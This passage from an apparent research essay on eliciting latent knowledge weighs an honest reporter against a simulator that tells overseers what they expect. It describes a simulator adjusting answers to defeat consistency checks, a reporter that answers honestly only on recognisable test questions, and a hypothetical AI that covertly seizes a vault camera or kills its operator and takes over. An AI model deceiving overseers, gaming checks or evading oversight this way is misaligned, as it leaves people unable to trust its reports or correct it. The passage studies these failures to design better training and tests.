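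Developers might search for the changes to human beliefs that most improve predictions, to give people the best available model of the world directly. But that model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people could use it to predict the video and still be unable to label whether the diamond was there.

### Comparing many answers at once

Developers can also choose questions that are easy to answer separately but hard to answer consistently. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a thief steals a diamond and hides the theft by raising a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each attempt after that, so by the tenth it goes up between two frames of the camera's video. The honest reporter answers every time that the diamond is gone. The simulator gives that answer nine times and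 then switches to "safe", although the tenth theft is almost identical to the ninth.

A penalty on abrupt changes would discourage this, but developers would need to measure how much the world had changed between attempts. Distances between the predictor's internal states may not measure this well. If the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the state but reverses the fact, so an honest reporter would also change its answers abruptly.

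Christiano and colleagues suspect that a simulator can always find a way to look consistent, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They sketch a way to defeat checks for suspicious correlations, such as one between camera tampering and successful defences. The simulator starts with the answers a person would give, searches for pairs of events that will look oddly linked across many scenarios, and adjusts its answers to cancel those links.

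To adjust its answers in the right direction, the simulator needs information about which way people's expectations are wrong, and a model much smaller than the predictor might be enough to provide it. In their example, the human's Bayes net has size *N*, the smaller model has size 2*N*, and the predictor's net has size 10¹²*N*. If the computation for one run is proportional to size, a thousand runs of the smaller model take 2,000*N*. An honest reporter that examines a millionth of the predictor's net takes 1,000,000*N*, or 500 times as much.

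A reader of the 2021 report objected that a model of size 2*N* would miss most of what the predictor knows. If a plan used an exotic attack that only the predictor understood, the simulator would adjust its answers wrongly and fail the check. The reply was that the simulator needs only a rough idea of which way people are wrong, because the most suspicious correlations come from people's largest errors, and a slightly better model will probably notice those. Neither side offered measurements, so it is unclear how large the intermediate model would have to be.

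The simulator might even score better than the honest reporter on these checks. People hold some mistaken beliefs about which events go together, so true answers will sometimes look inconsistent to them. A simulator can shift its correlations in whichever direction raises its score. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this would make the whole approach fail.

### Hard on average, not just in the worst case

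A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on at least some inputs. It is hard on average if every fast method fails on a substantial share of inputs drawn at random. Training questions that resist shortcuts need to be hard on average, because a shortcut that fails on one question in a billion still works almost every time. The conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, is about the worst case. Proving it would not give developers a way to write questions that are usually hard.

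*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem that seems to be hard on average for networks with a fixed number of layers. An object can have any of 60 orientations, and a list of rotations turns it from one to the next. The task is to name the final orientation. Applying the rotations one at a time gives the right answer, and a random guess is right one time in 60. The rotations form the group A₅.

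As with filler tokens, a longer list gives a transformer more to process in parallel but no extra layers in which to build one result on another. The class TC⁰ describes circuits with this limit. They can count, and their size grows polynomially with the input's length, but their depth stays constant. The class NC¹ allows depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough to combine the rotations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, which takes seven rounds for a list of 128. The standard conjecture is that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not. If so, the rotation problem is one of them, because every problem in NC¹ can be translated into it.

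This problem also has a special property that links its worst case to its average case. Let the rotations be *g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ. Choose random rotations *h*₀, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ and replace each *g*ᵢ with *h*ᵢ₋₁⁻¹*g*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, where ⁻¹ means the reverse rotation. Neighbouring terms cancel, so the new list combines to

*h*₀⁻¹ (*g*₁*g*₂…*g*ₙ) *h*ₙ.

The new list is completely random, but anyone who can solve it can undo *h*₀ and *h*ₙ to recover the answer to the original. If a fixed-depth circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random lists, one could solve any list by disguising it many times and comparing the answers. So if some lists are hard, random ones are too, but there is no known method like this for questions about robberies.

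He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of up to 128 rotations. Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right. When filler replaced those steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Networks trained to answer without written steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

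The limit nearly quadrupled each time the number of layers doubled, so a deep network might follow a long list. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that deeper transformers of fixed numerical precision can solve more problems than shallower ones. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) stresses that depth in this theory means how a circuit grows with its input, not a particular number of layers. The conjecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a given network will fail at any particular list length.

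In practice, large models can fail much sooner. He et al. gave the rotation problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, no model got more than 3% of the problems right, even on lists of four rotations. With written reasoning, the largest model got 62% of the four-rotation problems right.

A question can take the overseer many steps and still have a shortcut. If all the rotations are about a single axis, the overseer takes 128 steps to follow a list of 128 rotations, but a network can add up the angles. The small transformers solved these lists without writing out any intermediate steps.

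The limit on fixed-depth networks also applies to the predictor. If the predictor makes only one forward pass, its state can't contain the answer to a long rotation problem, so the honest reporter can't read it there. Honesty gains an advantage only if the predictor works through the steps over many passes and the reporter then reads the result. He and colleagues prove that whenever a model answers accurately after writing out its reasoning, a shallow circuit can extract the answer from what the model wrote, so this reading can be quick. Training a model to internalise its written steps doesn't remove the limit, because the model still answers in a single pass.

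The theory is less encouraging for amplification trees. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) says that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve certain problems if the conjecture is true, including evaluating logical formulas. A tree that combines yes-or-no answers does something similar, but the result concerns formulas with no limit on how deeply they nest. A tree with five rounds of splitting has only about ten stages, five down and five up. If each assistant answers in one pass, the conjecture doesn't rule out a fixed-depth network that predicts the tree's verdict, however many assistants work in parallel.

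### An assumption that could fail

The conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is unproved. He and his colleagues listed it as open in September 2026 and call it the only unproved assumption in their paper, though some of their bounds use a slightly stronger version that covers every sufficiently long list.

In a blog post of November 24, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the new proofs. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now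 seemed close and that some of the new algorithms would break cryptographic systems now in use. Neither post reports that anyone has settled whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

Questions that rely on an assumption of this kind could stop resisting shortcuts if someone refutes it. However, training does not always find a shortcut that exists in theory. For one group of 60 elements, a fixed-depth circuit can solve lists of any length, but the networks that He and colleagues trained to answer without written steps got only a quarter of the lists of length 128 right.

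### A few hard questions among many easy ones

Even perfectly resistant questions have little effect if they are rare, just as long forced mates had little effect on the chess networks' average accuracy. If 1% of the training questions resist every shortcut and have yes-or-no answers, a simulator that guesses on them gets half wrong. This adds only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, to its disagreement with the labels. If the simulator uses 5 units of computation per answer and the honest reporter uses 20, as in the earlier table, the honest reporter scores better only when *λ* is below 0.005/15, or about 0.0003, assuming the overseer makes no mistakes. If the overseer errs on 0.5% of the questions and the simulator reproduces those errors, the honest reporter's advantage disappears.

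Developers could ask questions with more possible answers. With 60 equally likely answers, a guesser is wrong 98% of the time and adds 0.98 points of disagreement instead of 0.5. Developers could also give the resistant questions more weight. If each one counts 20 times, they make up about 17% of the total weight, and a guesser on the yes-or-no version adds 8.4 points of disagreement. Honesty then beats the simulator for *λ* up to about 0.0056.

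But weighting doesn't help against a reporter that can recognise the resistant questions. Such a reporter could translate honestly on those and take the shortcut on all the others. With the weighting above, its average cost is

0.83 × 5 + 0.17 × 20 ≈ 7.5 units,

and it matches every label. A reporter that is always honest also matches every label but uses 20 units. The mixed reporter therefore scores better unless recognising the resistant questions takes more than about 12 units per answer.

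Questions that resist shortcuts must also look like ordinary ones. Hashing and rotation problems are easy to recognise, but a theft planted by a human operator can look like ordinary vault activity. That makes it a better training question, even though there is no proof that it resists shortcuts. Developers would have to plant thefts without leaving a statistical trace, for example by varying the operators and the time of day.

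### Tampering that no overseer can detect

No training set can correctly label tampering that every overseer would miss. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that nobody else knows. It runs a series of operations that looks harmless but corrupts the computer's memory and lets the AI control the camera. An honest reporter can find this in the predictor's state, but an exact simulator of the overseer answers "safe", because even the best-informed overseer would.

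A shortcut simulator will usually answer "safe" as well, because the video looks normal. A strange enough plan might upset its heuristics and make it answer "stolen", but only by luck. If a search finds 100 plans that use the transistor attack and the simulator happens to reject 90 of them, the search can still return any of the other ten. A mixed reporter would catch the attack only if the plan resembled the training questions on which it had learned to answer honestly.

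Training on operators' labels may not help here either. A person who carried out this attack would probably have stumbled on it by accident and be as surprised as anyone watching, so a reporter that predicts operators' labels would still answer "safe". Worse, Christiano and colleagues suggest that the most likely explanation for such a skilful attack might be that a more intelligent AI has killed the operator and taken over. A reporter that had learned to predict the labels might then predict whatever that AI would enter.

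### Measuring resistance

Researchers could test whether a set of questions resists shortcuts by comparing fast verdicts with deliberated ones. They would plant facts to know the right answers, and have an overseer deliberate at length on each question. For some questions, a second overseer of the same kind would deliberate independently. They would then train fast models of several sizes on the final verdicts, without the overseer's notes, and test them on new questions.

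Let *a* be the share of deliberated verdicts that the best fast model predicts, *r* the share that a second deliberation reproduces, and *b* the share matched by always giving the most common verdict. One measure of resistance is

*R* = 1 − (*a* − *b*)/(*r* − *b*).

*R* is 1 when the fast model does no better than always guessing the most common verdict, and 0 when it predicts the overseer as well as a second deliberation does. With *b* at 60%, *r* at 90% and *a* at 75%, *R* is 0.5.

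The researchers should calculate *R* separately for questions where appearances are misleading but the overseer is not fooled, because those questions favour honesty. A high *R* on questions the overseer gets wrong would also be useful, because it would mean a reporter could not easily learn the overseer's mistakes. They should also train a reporter with access to the planted facts and measure how much computation it needs. If it needs more than the shortcut does, a high *R* may not be enough for training to produce an honest reporter.

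To separate the amount of work from difficulty, researchers could increase the overseer's work tenfold in two ways. One version would ask every sub-question ten times in different words. The other would add steps that each depend on the result of the last. If *R* rose only in the second version, the dependence between steps would matter more than the amount of work.

When the overseer is an AI that reasons in writing, researchers can also cut its reasoning short. When He and colleagues kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and forced an immediate answer, the model was right 13%, 33% and 60% of the time. The correct answer had already appeared in the part they kept in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. The same test on an overseer's reasoning would show how late its verdict could still change. But it would not replace training fast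 models on the verdicts, because a model interrupted in its reasoning has had no practice at guessing the conclusion it would have reached.

A low *R* would show that a shortcut exists, but a high *R* would hold only for the networks and the number of labels tested. Better network designs can greatly reduce the computation a shortcut needs, as they did in chess, so developers would have to repeat the test as models improve.
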